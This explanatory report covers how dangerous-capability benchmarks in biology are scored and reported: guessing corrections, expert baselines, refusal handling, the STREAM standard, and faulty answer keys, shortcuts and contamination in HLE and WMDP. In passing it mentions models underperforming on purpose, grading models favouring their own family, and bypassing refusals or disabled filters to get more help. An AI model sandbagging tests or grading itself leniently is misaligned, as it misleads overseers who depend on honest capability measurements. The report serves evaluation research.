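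The other argument concerns contamination, since a model may score well because its training data included the questions. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can publish one example and still keep most of the benefits of a private test. Marshall and colleagues have withheld a set of BioTIER prompts from everyone else. If a model does much better on the released prompts than on the hidden ones, its developer may have trained it on the released set. This safeguard can weaken with use, because an evaluator who tests a model through a company's service has to send the hidden prompts to the company's computers. Their secrecy then depends partly on the company.

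How much a developer should disclose may also depend on what it claims. The Forum reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer says its model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check a reassuring claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer might publish only the overall level of risk. This seems reasonable for each report on its own, but if a company usually publishes detailed results and then releases one unusually brief report, an attacker could guess which model is worth trying.

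## Scoring answers, comparing with people and reporting the results

Once experts have reviewed and screened the questions, an evaluator scores a model's answers. Two evaluators can get quite different scores from the same model and questions if they mark answers or treat refusals differently. Readers also need something to compare the score with, usually the results of a group of people, and enough detail to judge whether the comparison is fair.

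### Four ways to mark an answer

Marking against an answer key requires no judgement, but the options can reveal the correct one. If a biology teacher tends to make the correct option the longest, a model can score well by always picking the longest one, without knowing any biology.

The format of the question can also hide differences between models. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct option, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. After that report came out, SecureBio, which built the test, published a recommendation to use a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct option. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed and colleagues. Anyone who read only OpenAI's report would have thought that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virology experiments.

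Human graders can mark open answers and recognise a correct answer that nobody expected, but they also disagree, get tired and may mark an answer more generously if they think a person wrote it. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good practice with an invented example in which three experts each spend about eight minutes marking every answer, in random order and without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. At that rate, the three experts would need about 400 hours between them to mark one answer to each of B3's 1,010 prompts for every new model.

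Many developers therefore have a second AI model mark the answers. This is fast, but McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which grading models recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably. Marking each answer several times and taking the median reduces random variation but doesn't remove a consistent bias.

The usual check is to have experts mark a sample of the same answers. In another invented example, three experts mark 10% of the answers, and their marks have a correlation of about 0.8 with the grading model's. This correlation shows only that the experts and the grading model rank answers in a similar order. If the grading model gave every answer one mark too many, the correlation would be just as high, and the model under test could cross a danger threshold it should have stayed below. Developers should also publish the average difference in marks.

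A program can also check the finished work. In ABC-Bench, the set of three practical biology tasks from SecureBio, a program tests each submission against a list of criteria and gives partial credit for each one it meets. Anyone can repeat the marking and get the same result. But a program checks only what its author thought of, and partial credit can give a high score to work that is useless in practice. For example, a bread recipe with the right flour, water and yeast but no baking step might get three marks out of four.

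A program's score can also understate a model's ability. In ABC-Bench's laboratory follow-up, o4-mini succeeded more often with a real robot than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model didn't always check its work in the simulation, whereas in the laboratory a person ran its instructions and passed back the error messages until the instructions worked.

### Guessing and sampling error

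On a multiple-choice test, some correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, its expected score *s* is:

s = k + 0.25 × (1 − k)

Rearranging this gives the correction for guessing:

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 64% on four-choice questions corresponds to knowing 52% of the answers and guessing the rest. Correcting for guessing matters most for low scores. After unlearning, Zephyr-7B's corrected score on WMDP's biology questions fell from about 52% to about 8%. Its raw score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, which understates how much knowledge it lost.

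The corrected figure is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer. A model can often rule out some of the options. If it could always rule out two of the four, a score of 64% would mean that it knew only 28% of the answers. Tempting wrong options have the opposite effect. If a model chose one every time it didn't know the answer, it would never guess correctly, and a score of 64% would mean that it knew 64% of the answers.

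Scores also depend on which questions the writers happened to include. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 60% correct, this gives:

| Number of questions | Example | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | The private bioweapons set in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report | ±17 |
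| 100 | A round number for comparison | ±10 |
| 1,273 | WMDP's biology questions | ±3 |

Correcting for guessing widens these margins by a third, because the formula divides by 0.75. The margins are still too narrow if many questions depend on the same skill, a flaw the B3 developers criticized in earlier benchmarks.

Whether this margin matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Future Ethics, an AI research lab, reports that NIST's February 2026 guidance on statistical models distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from "generalized accuracy". The evaluator can ignore the choice of questions when measuring only how a model did on these 100 questions, but not when estimating how much biology the model understands.

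Running the same test repeatedly shows how much a model's answers vary between runs, but it doesn't make up for a small set of questions. Even that variation can be hard to see with only a few runs. Liu and colleagues ran each ABC-Bench task ten times per model, and two models got perfect scores every time on the laboratory robot task. The published result is 1.00 ± 0.00, but a model that failed one run in five would still have about an 11% chance of ten perfect runs.

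### Who the experts were

For a human baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also required at least one year of experience in molecular biology and two years of programming in Python, and they checked applicants' CVs. Participants had up to five hours for each task and could use the internet but not AI. They received $200 per completed task, whatever their score, as long as they made a reasonable effort.

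| Task | People | Average human score | Range of average model scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | 13 | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

The model scores exclude refusals, and the second row covers only the four models with a published score. Participants spent 175 hours on the tasks, about five hours per attempt, so most seem to have used nearly all of their time.

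Hardly any of the experts seem to have scored near their average of 0.33 on the fragment task. Liu and colleagues also published each model's percentile among the twelve experts. A model that averaged 0.75 was at the 58th percentile, while one that averaged 0.76 and one with a perfect score were both at the 92nd. This means that seven experts scored below 0.75, four scored about 0.75 and one scored 1.00. The top five account for almost all the points behind the average, so the other seven must have scored close to zero.

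Every model beat the median expert on this task, but this is weaker evidence of expert skill than it sounds, because the median expert scored almost nothing. Beating the five people who completed most of the task would be much better evidence. Several models scored within those five people's range, and one matched their highest score.

Some of the people who failed probably knew the biology but couldn't get their programs to work. Liu and colleagues corrected simple typing errors before marking but still found mistakes in both programming logic and biology. They acknowledge that an expert would normally do the fragment task with a dedicated design tool or by hand. People also had to hand in a working program, whereas models could hand in the finished fragments, so one coding mistake could lower a person's score more than a model's.

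Other differences favoured the people. They received an older version of the instructions with more hints about the method. The models' version left out these hints because newer models did better without them. On the robot task, the models got a copy of a manual that people could find online but the models' web tool couldn't retrieve.

The pay may have given people too little reason to do their best. Someone who used all five hours earned about $40 an hour, compared with nearly $100 for GPQA's experts, and a better answer earned nothing extra. McCaslin and colleagues warn that an evaluator who doesn't get people's best work may set the baseline too low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In their hypothetical example of good practice, experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores.

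Liu and colleagues use the phrase "expert level" for these results, while conceding that there is no consensus on who counts as an expert. Their data support the narrower claim that the models outperformed most of a small group of biologists who could program, on tasks that required programming, within five hours. That is still an important result, since many people with a PhD in biology would do no better. But it doesn't show that the models match experienced molecular biologists using their usual tools, which "expert level" can easily imply. A developer that uses the phrase should say which experts it means.

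### Scoring a model that refuses to answer

Scoring refusals as zeros can badly understate a model's capability. On the fragment task, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of the time and got full marks whenever it answered. Counting its refusals as failures would lower its average to about 0.42, below the 0.75 of Kimi K2.5, which almost never refused. Someone who bypassed the refusals might get far better help from Claude than that ranking suggests.

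Liu and colleagues therefore leave refused attempts out of the average. They count an attempt as refused if the company's service blocks it, or if the model cites safety concerns and submits a partial answer or none. A language model reads the transcripts to find the second kind. They mark a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the attempts.

This correction is better than counting refusals as zeros, but it assumes that the model would have done equally well on the attempts it refused. That may well be wrong if the model tends to refuse harder versions of a task. Claude Opus 4.6's published score is 1.00, but its average could have been as low as about 0.42 if it had answered everything and failed all the attempts it refused.

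Scores can't be corrected when a model refuses every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, so their results are blank. The refusals are a good sign for the models' safeguards, but they leave the capability unmeasured. The much older Claude Sonnet 4 refused nothing and scored 0.39, so developers can't assume that a newer model with a blank result lacks the skill.

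When SecureBio assessed two early versions of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI disabled the filter that blocks biological content in its service so that fewer answers would be blocked. On the tests of biological knowledge, the model exceeded all of the expert human scores. A model may still refuse to answer when the filter is off, so some developers also train a version that answers any question.

That kind of training can change more than refusals. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, and they recommend testing both versions.

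### Refusals change after release

A developer can adjust a model's safeguards after release, so the model's refusal score may soon be out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests of models from ten developers in October and early November 2026. BioTIER scores each model separately on the share of hazardous prompts it refuses and the share of harmless prompts it answers.

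Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later. The increase, about 28 of the 144 prompts, is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. The model still refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts. Anthropic says it has been reducing false alarms in its safety classifiers, the separate systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% in early November, so it answered about 34 more of the 398 prompts it should have refused. Its score on harmless prompts was already at least 97% and rose only slightly.

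SecureBio traced both changes to how often the companies' services blocked a request, which suggests that the companies changed the filters around the models. In an earlier change that fits this pattern, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%. Almost all of its refusals were now blocks by the service, whereas previously the model itself had declined. Most of the other models in the autumn tests barely changed.

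Refusal scores should therefore be reported with a date. So should capability scores measured through a company's public service, because a stricter filter could lower them even if the model itself hasn't changed. Evaluators also need to report both of BioTIER's scores, since the refusal score alone would not have shown the change in Claude Opus 5.5. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* likewise recommends that developers report how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

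### What STREAM asks developers to report

Few readers could spot any of these problems from a model report that gives only a score. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, lists what a developer should publish about each chemical or biological benchmark. It has 28 criteria in six groups, although some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

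| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns and what a score would imply |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | What the questions are like and who or what marks the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how it tried to get the model's best performance |
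| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, margins of error, number of runs and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind and how long it had to consider the results |

To show that a benchmark is relevant to a threat, a report must name the kind of attacker, the kind of misuse and the ability that would help the attacker. It should also state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. A developer who chose them afterwards could set the threshold for danger just above the model's result.

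In the standard's invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores lower very probably lacks expert skill, but a higher score is only weak evidence of that skill. The threshold needs a margin of error, because a model that scores 55% on a 100-question test could easily have a true accuracy above 60%.

To meet the criteria for test construction, a developer should first state the number of questions. If it used only part of a benchmark, it should explain how it chose that part, since picking the hardest questions would make a capable model look weak. It should also describe the answer format, any departure from the benchmark's recommended method, and how the answer key was written and checked.

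If people marked the answers, the report should give their number, qualifications and instructions, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements. If a model marked them, the report should name the model, include an example of its instructions and state whether anyone compared its marks with experts' marks.

For a human baseline, the report should state how many people took part, what qualified them and how the developer found them. It should also give their scores with a margin of error, the time and tools they had, their pay or other incentives, and any differences between their test and the model's. Liu and colleagues provide nearly all of this for ABC-Bench, perhaps partly because two of them also helped write STREAM.

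The model report itself must include these details, even if they have already been published elsewhere. They take only a few sentences, and including them saves readers from having to piece together the evidence from several papers.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why it has none and offer another comparison. The easiest is with an earlier model, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet effect. If each model is only slightly better than the last, every report can show a small improvement even when the latest model is far beyond the level that first worried people.

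### What three reports left out

Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues counted when they applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, at least one report fully or partly met 16. That figure combines the best parts of all three reports, and the results for individual tests were much lower:

- **o3:** 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk.
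- **Claude Opus 4:** at most 11 of 23 for any test.
- **Gemini 2.5 Pro:** at most 5 of 19 for any test.

The companies often left out different information that would have improved their reports. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to the company's results for six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the experts took the harder version of the virology test, in which they had to find every correct option, so that comparison favours the model. Reed and colleagues disclose this below their chart.

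There were seven criteria that no report met. Besides lacking example questions, none fully described how the developer had tried to get the model's best performance, and none explained what evidence would have led to a different conclusion about risk. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating.

In its conclusion about o3, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have put them in its high-risk category. On three of the four tests it reported, o3 matched or clearly beat the experts, and OpenAI said the other test was close to saturation. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that OpenAI didn't explain how it got from these scores to "close". Without an explanation, readers can't tell what score would have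 been high enough.

The study's three authors all helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. For most tests, two of them first judged the report separately, and they invited the companies to dispute the results. They also chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so the average model report was probably worse.

### Later assessments

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a July comparison of seven companies, also found more detail in the Claude Opus 4 report than in the Gemini 2.5 Pro one. It found no chemical or biological tests for DeepSeek's R1. The institute's November update noted that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered biological risks but not chemical ones.

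The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded how well nine companies assess the risks of their current models:

| Grade for risk assessment | Companies |
|---|---|
| C+ | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| D+ | Meta |
| D− | xAI |
| F | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral, Z.ai |

Google DeepMind's reports were still slightly less detailed than those of the other two leaders. No company had run a human uplift trial on the model the institute examined, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

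xAI did much better in *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), which used an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models. xAI scored about 80%, level with Anthropic and Microsoft, while most developers scored below 60%. This is compatible with the experts' result because the system checks only whether a document covers certain topics, so a developer can score well by documenting weak tests thoroughly. The experts also judged the tests themselves, and one found "gaping holes" in xAI's.

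None of these assessments uses STREAM's criteria, so they can't show how far reporting has improved since spring 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that, apart from public benchmarks, the methods and results of biological risk tests are often very opaque. It doubts that fear of helping attackers fully explains this.

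According to the Future of Life Institute, California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois now require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model. The summaries must include the results and how much outside evaluators took part. The passages the institute cites don't mention human baselines, refusals or scoring methods, so a company might comply and still leave out most of what STREAM recommends. The EU's code of practice is more specific about the tests themselves, which must be reproducible and valid.

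## Faults that remain after expert review

A model report can meet every criterion in STREAM and still rest on bad questions. Reviewers miss some faults, and others appear only after publication. Wrong answers in the key usually lower a model's score. Shortcuts (clues that let a model pick the right option without understanding the question) and contamination (earlier exposure to the questions or answers) raise it. A saturated benchmark can no longer separate the best models. In a test of dangerous capabilities, faults that lower scores deserve the most attention because they can make a dangerous model look safe.

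### Wrong answers in the key

The best-documented case is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic subjects. HLE doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but its builders, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also led the work on WMDP. Phan, Gatti and colleagues kept only questions that leading models got wrong, then put those questions through two rounds of expert review (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

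The filter, which discards questions that models answer correctly, probably let in many of the errors found later. A model can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the question stays in either way. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and the models can answer 80% of the rest. The filter discards 760 sound questions and keeps the other 190, along with all 50 faulty ones, unless a model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The error rate rises from 5% to 21%, and reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 50 faulty questions to bring it back to 5%.

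HLE's reviewers had little chance of catching wrong answers. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. GPQA's experts took about 15 minutes per question and had to work out the answer themselves.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed the problem when it tried its technology on the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). It then audited the text-only questions using human experts and AI analysis. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* reports that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. The share of answers that are actually wrong may differ, because papers can be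 mistaken too and some questions may have published evidence on both sides. Questions with such conflicting evidence still don't belong in an exam that allows only one right answer.

The HLE team responded with its own check and revised its paper in September 2025. On a health-focused subset, its experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, which is the lowest estimate. Under a counting rule closer to FutureHouse's, the figure rose to 25%, so much of the dispute is about how to count.

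FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba examined all 2,500 (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*). Outside experts judged each question and answer, and several AI models attempted each question repeatedly. Alibaba's own experts then made the decision, accepting 668 questions unchanged. Where a faulty question looked repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and Alibaba's experts settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled "uncertain", with a note on what kind of specialist could resolve them.

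The 73% figure is not HLE's error rate, because the team accepted a question unchanged only if it saw no serious ambiguity. The effect of the corrections on scores gives a better estimate. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average across the benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on questions that originally had an error in the wording or the answer key. If scores on the other questions barely changed, the erroneous ones made up roughly a quarter of the total. That is close to the share the two earlier checks found in narrower subjects.

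The gains may be somewhat inflated. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help decide which questions looked wrong, and sometimes how to repair them, so the corrections may favour answers that models already give. Experts made every final decision, which reduces this problem, but experts who hadn't seen any model's answer would provide a more independent check. Alibaba also develops models that compete on HLE.

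Wrong answer keys limit the score of a model that answers correctly. If 50 keys in a 1,000-question test are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A second model that makes ten mistakes on the other 950 questions, but shares the writers' misconceptions on 20 of the 50 faulty ones, scores 96% and ranks above the first. A gap of a point or two near the top is therefore poor evidence about which model knows more.

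The ceiling that wrong answer keys put on scores can do more harm when a developer relies on a fixed threshold. Suppose a company treats a score of 85% as a sign of danger, and 18% of the keys are wrong. A model with perfect knowledge would score about 82% and miss the threshold. Comparing the model with experts who took the same test is safer, since wrong keys lower the experts' scores too. It isn't completely safe, because experts may be more likely than a model to share a misconception common in their field.

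Scoring can also break after a careful review. Some websites used in OSWorld, a benchmark in which models operate a computer, later changed their layout, and the marking program could no longer find the content it was meant to check. This made measured performance on the Chrome browser tasks 28% too low, according to a list in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. Cybersecurity questions about current software could age in a similar way, so reviews need to be dated and repeated.

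### Clues in the answer options

Suppose someone covers up an exam question and shows only the four options:

- A. The hinge.
- B. The screws.
- C. The pins, which only the right key lifts to the height at which the cylinder can turn.
- D. The handle.

In a question about which part of a lock stops the wrong key from working, most people would pick C, the correct option, without seeing the question. The writer worded that option carefully and precisely but put much less effort into the others.

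Many of WMDP's biology questions have this fault. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data and wanted to know whether the model lacked that knowledge. Clever guessing could have obscured the answer, so they first looked for shortcuts in the questions. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

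O'Brien and colleagues then showed the options, without the questions, to three publicly downloadable models, which scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, or about 32%. Random guessing would have produced about 20 such questions. The researchers removed the 405 and kept the other 868 as a stricter test. The published scores imply that the same three models got 27% to 34% of those 868 right from the options alone. Another model might do better, since the researchers kept only questions that at least one of these three had missed.

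The table compares two of their own models, which differ only in their training data:

| WMDP biology questions | Ordinary model | Model trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% |
| The 405 with shortcuts | 73.3% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% |

The filtered model beat random guessing by 16 percentage points on the full set, which suggests it still knew a fair amount, but by only nine on the stricter set. Anyone using only the full set would have underestimated how well the filtering worked.

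Knowledge of biology clearly helped on the 405 questions too, since the ordinary model beat the filtered one by more than 16 points on them, compared with nine on the rest. One reason may be that many of the options are complete statements about biology, so a biologist who can see that three are false can answer without reading the question. Discarding all 405 therefore removes some fair questions along with the bad ones, and a developer might do better to publish scores both with and without them.

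O'Brien and colleagues also built a version that never presents the options together. They calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. They had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without a list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance. But the method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

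Expert reviewers tend to miss shortcuts, such as a correct option that is longer than the others, because they read the question and options together and usually know the answer. They see a long, precise option that is correct and three short ones that are wrong, as they hoped to. Their comments may even make the problem worse. If a reviewer objects that the correct option isn't quite true in every case, the writer will probably add a qualification, which makes the option longer. A single long correct answer is not a fault, so the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares option lengths across hundreds of questions.

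Before publication, a developer can easily count how often the longest option is correct and test a few models on the options without the questions. Neither check needs an expert. Writers can then lengthen the wrong options or shorten the right ones.

### Questions and answers that leak

A model could also pick the right option without seeing the question if it had memorised the benchmark. To guard against this, O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. It scored highest of the three models when shown only the options, so memorisation can't be the main explanation.

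This defence no longer works for newer models. Developers train them on large collections of web pages, which may include the benchmark, papers that print sample questions with their answers, and forum threads debating the questions. A model with a web browser can also find these pages during the test.

If a model with web search finds the scientific paper on which a question is based, the test is arguably still fair, since an attacker's model could do the same. O'Brien and colleagues tested how much such a source helps, using 1,000 new multiple-choice questions based on the summaries of biology papers. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the research, explains that the team's filtered model scored close to chance without the summary but nearly as well as the ordinary model with it. If a model finds the answer key instead, its answer shows only that it can copy. Switching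 off web search prevents copying but may lead evaluators to underestimate the help a real user would get. Blocking the sites that host the benchmark and reading the model's search history takes more work but keeps the test realistic.

To keep questions out of training data, benchmark makers commonly put a long random string of characters, often called a canary, in every file and ask developers to discard any document that contains it. The string also provides a rough test for leakage, because a model that can complete it was almost certainly trained on at least one of the files. But filtering depends on developers cooperating, and someone who translates a question or quotes it in a blog post will probably leave the string out. A model that can't complete the string may therefore still have been trained on the questions.

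Private questions are a stronger defence, and both HLE and BioTIER hold some back. Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions reveals more when there are more private ones. Suppose a model gets 80% on 1,000 public questions and 70% on the private ones. With 200 private questions, the margin of error on that ten-point gap is about seven points, so the gap is probably real. With 50, the margin is about 13 points, and the gap could easily be chance. The comparison is also valid only if the private questions are as hard as the public ones.

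Leakage normally makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. But a model can look safer than it is when developers use a benchmark's material to decide what it shouldn't learn. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of suspicious terms from the papers that accompany WMDP, and EleutherAI notes that the benchmark's questions came from the same body of papers. The filtered models may therefore lack the specific knowledge WMDP tests but retain more of the wider subject. A test written by other experts from other sources would give better evidence that the wider knowledge is missing too.

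OpenAI has tried using answers that were not public when it ran the test. Its Bio-Probe evaluation appears in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). According to the description Turner (2026) quotes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 but had not yet shared the results publicly. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The aim is to explore whether a model could help researchers choose which hypotheses to test.

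A model can't have memorised a result that hasn't been published, although it may have been trained on the same academics' earlier papers. Using unpublished results gives the test an advantage over almost every other test of biological knowledge, but it also keeps the test small, at 21 results. If a model predicted 60% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way. Random guessing would get 14 or more right about 9% of the time and 15 or more about 4% of the time, so a model would need at least 15 to do clearly better than chance.

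Even a score of 15 might not mean much, because a model could reach it by always predicting success if 15 of the hypotheses turned out to be right. Using the model's stated probabilities makes the scoring finer, since a confident correct forecast can score higher than a hesitant one, but it doesn't add any experiments. The 21 results also come from only seven people, and results from one laboratory may depend on the same piece of knowledge.

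A set this small could still reveal a very large effect, since a score of 20 out of 21 would be hard to dismiss, but Bio-Probe couldn't reliably rank two good models. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right. It will also stop being useful quickly, because the academics will presumably publish their results and later models will train on them.

### Benchmarks that have become too easy

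Bio-Probe also sought new material because many older tests have become too easy for leading models. WMDP's biology questions left little room for improvement even at release. Since some of their answer keys are wrong and a third of the questions are open to guessing, a difference of a few points between two strong models would now be almost impossible to interpret.

Testers of leading models have largely stopped using WMDP. It is not among the knowledge benchmarks in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) or the biology tests listed in the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026). OpenAI's list shows two common ways of making a test harder. It includes older tests in a more demanding format, such as open-ended questions on laboratory protocols, and newer tasks in which the model has to predict how proteins will behave.

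The Virology Capabilities Test has lasted longer. When it came out in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, outperforming 94% of the experts it was compared with, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored about 61%, roughly three points more than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

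The test is therefore not strictly saturated, because scores are still rising and models have yet to earn 39% of the marks. But it stopped being useful some time ago for telling whether a model has surpassed the experts. The newest models' scores are close together, and disputed answer keys on three in every hundred questions could account for a three-point gap. GPT-6.2 Astra did about equally well on a revised version that SecureBio designed to resist shortcuts, so its high score probably doesn't come from guessing from clues.

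SecureBio's other tests give a less tidy picture:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with its predecessor |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | About three points higher |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Slightly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Lower |
| World-Class Biology, on highly specialised knowledge | Lower |

Scores that move in both directions suggest that these tests can still distinguish strong models. But they don't produce one reliable ranking, partly because models refuse some questions. In an earlier round of testing, SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on the human pathogen and molecular biology tests, yet scored higher than a new OpenAI model on the questions they answered.

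A plateau in scores can also mislead. Scores might level off at 70% because models have stopped improving, or because the other 30% of the questions have wrong keys or no clear answer. Reviewers can find out by looking at the questions that every leading model fails. If the models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, an expert should recheck the key. Zhai and colleagues found that a model's confidence is strongly associated with errors in a question or its key, so confidence could help reviewers decide which questions to recheck first.

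A test that is saturated for the largest models can still work well on others. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model, and WMDP clearly separated the ordinary one from the filtered one. It remains useful for small downloadable models and for research on removing knowledge. An easy test is also better than a hard one for showing that a model lacks knowledge, because failing a test that most models pass is strong evidence of a gap, provided that the model was trying and didn't refuse.

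Reusing old tests also lets people compare new models with earlier ones. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks are the only kind of evaluation that people can easily compare in numbers over time and between companies, a comparison that is lost if every new model gets a new test. Running the old and new tests side by side for a few model releases would show how their scores relate.

A saturated test is also an easy way to check the testing itself. If a company's last three models scored above 90% and the next one scores 60%, the drop probably means that a filter blocked some of the answers, the marking program broke, or the model did badly on purpose, rather than that the new model is worse at biology. On a harder test, where nobody knew what score to expect, the same failure could be mistaken for a lack of ability.

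## What a score says about real-world risk

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key measures only what a model can answer or produce during a test, but developers and governments want to know whether the model makes an attack more likely. SecureBio writes many of these benchmarks, and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describes the organisation's aim as moving beyond whether a model knows biology, towards whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

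### Four premises

Getting from "the model scores high" to "the model raises the risk of an attack" takes four premises:

1. The items measure a real skill.
2. Someone planning an attack would need that skill and not already have it.
3. That person could get the model to supply the skill, and could act on what it supplied.
4. No other obstacle would stop them anyway.

A reader who is 80% sure that the items measure a real skill, and 80% sure of each of the three later premises if the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion (0.8^4). But the premises also hold to different degrees for different people, so an obstacle that stops 99 out of 100 would-be attackers still lets one through.

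For leading models, the premise with the most support is that scores reflect real skill. Shortcuts and leaked questions inflate some scores, but lucky guessing can't explain why o4-mini's robot instructions worked in a real laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that benchmark performance doesn't establish that a model can carry an experiment through from start to finish. The robot result doesn't refute this, because it involved only one standard procedure.

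Developers could once skip most of the remaining argument when a model did worse than experts on biology tests, because they could say the model was unlikely to help much. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial described below, points out that models now beat experts on most of these tests. Developers who want to reassure people therefore have to show that one of the later premises fails.

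### Experts who have never attacked anyone

Benchmark writers rely on a threat model to decide which skills an attacker needs. Ackerman and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody who develops benchmarks has planned or carried out a biological attack, for a state or anyone else. Benchmark writers must therefore base their threat models on past cases and deduction rather than first-hand experience.

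Ackerman and colleagues cite Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart's argument that an evaluation works only if the evaluators are at least as good as attackers at spotting harmful uses. Attackers may also have stronger motives than evaluators to find an unusual route. For example, locksmiths testing a museum's security would probably write many questions about locks and might overlook a thief who hides inside until closing time.

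There is still a good case for using these threat models. Much of what an attack requires follows from biology and logistics, so an expert can work it out without criminal experience. A benchmark with no explicit threat model also contains assumptions about attackers, but readers can't see them.

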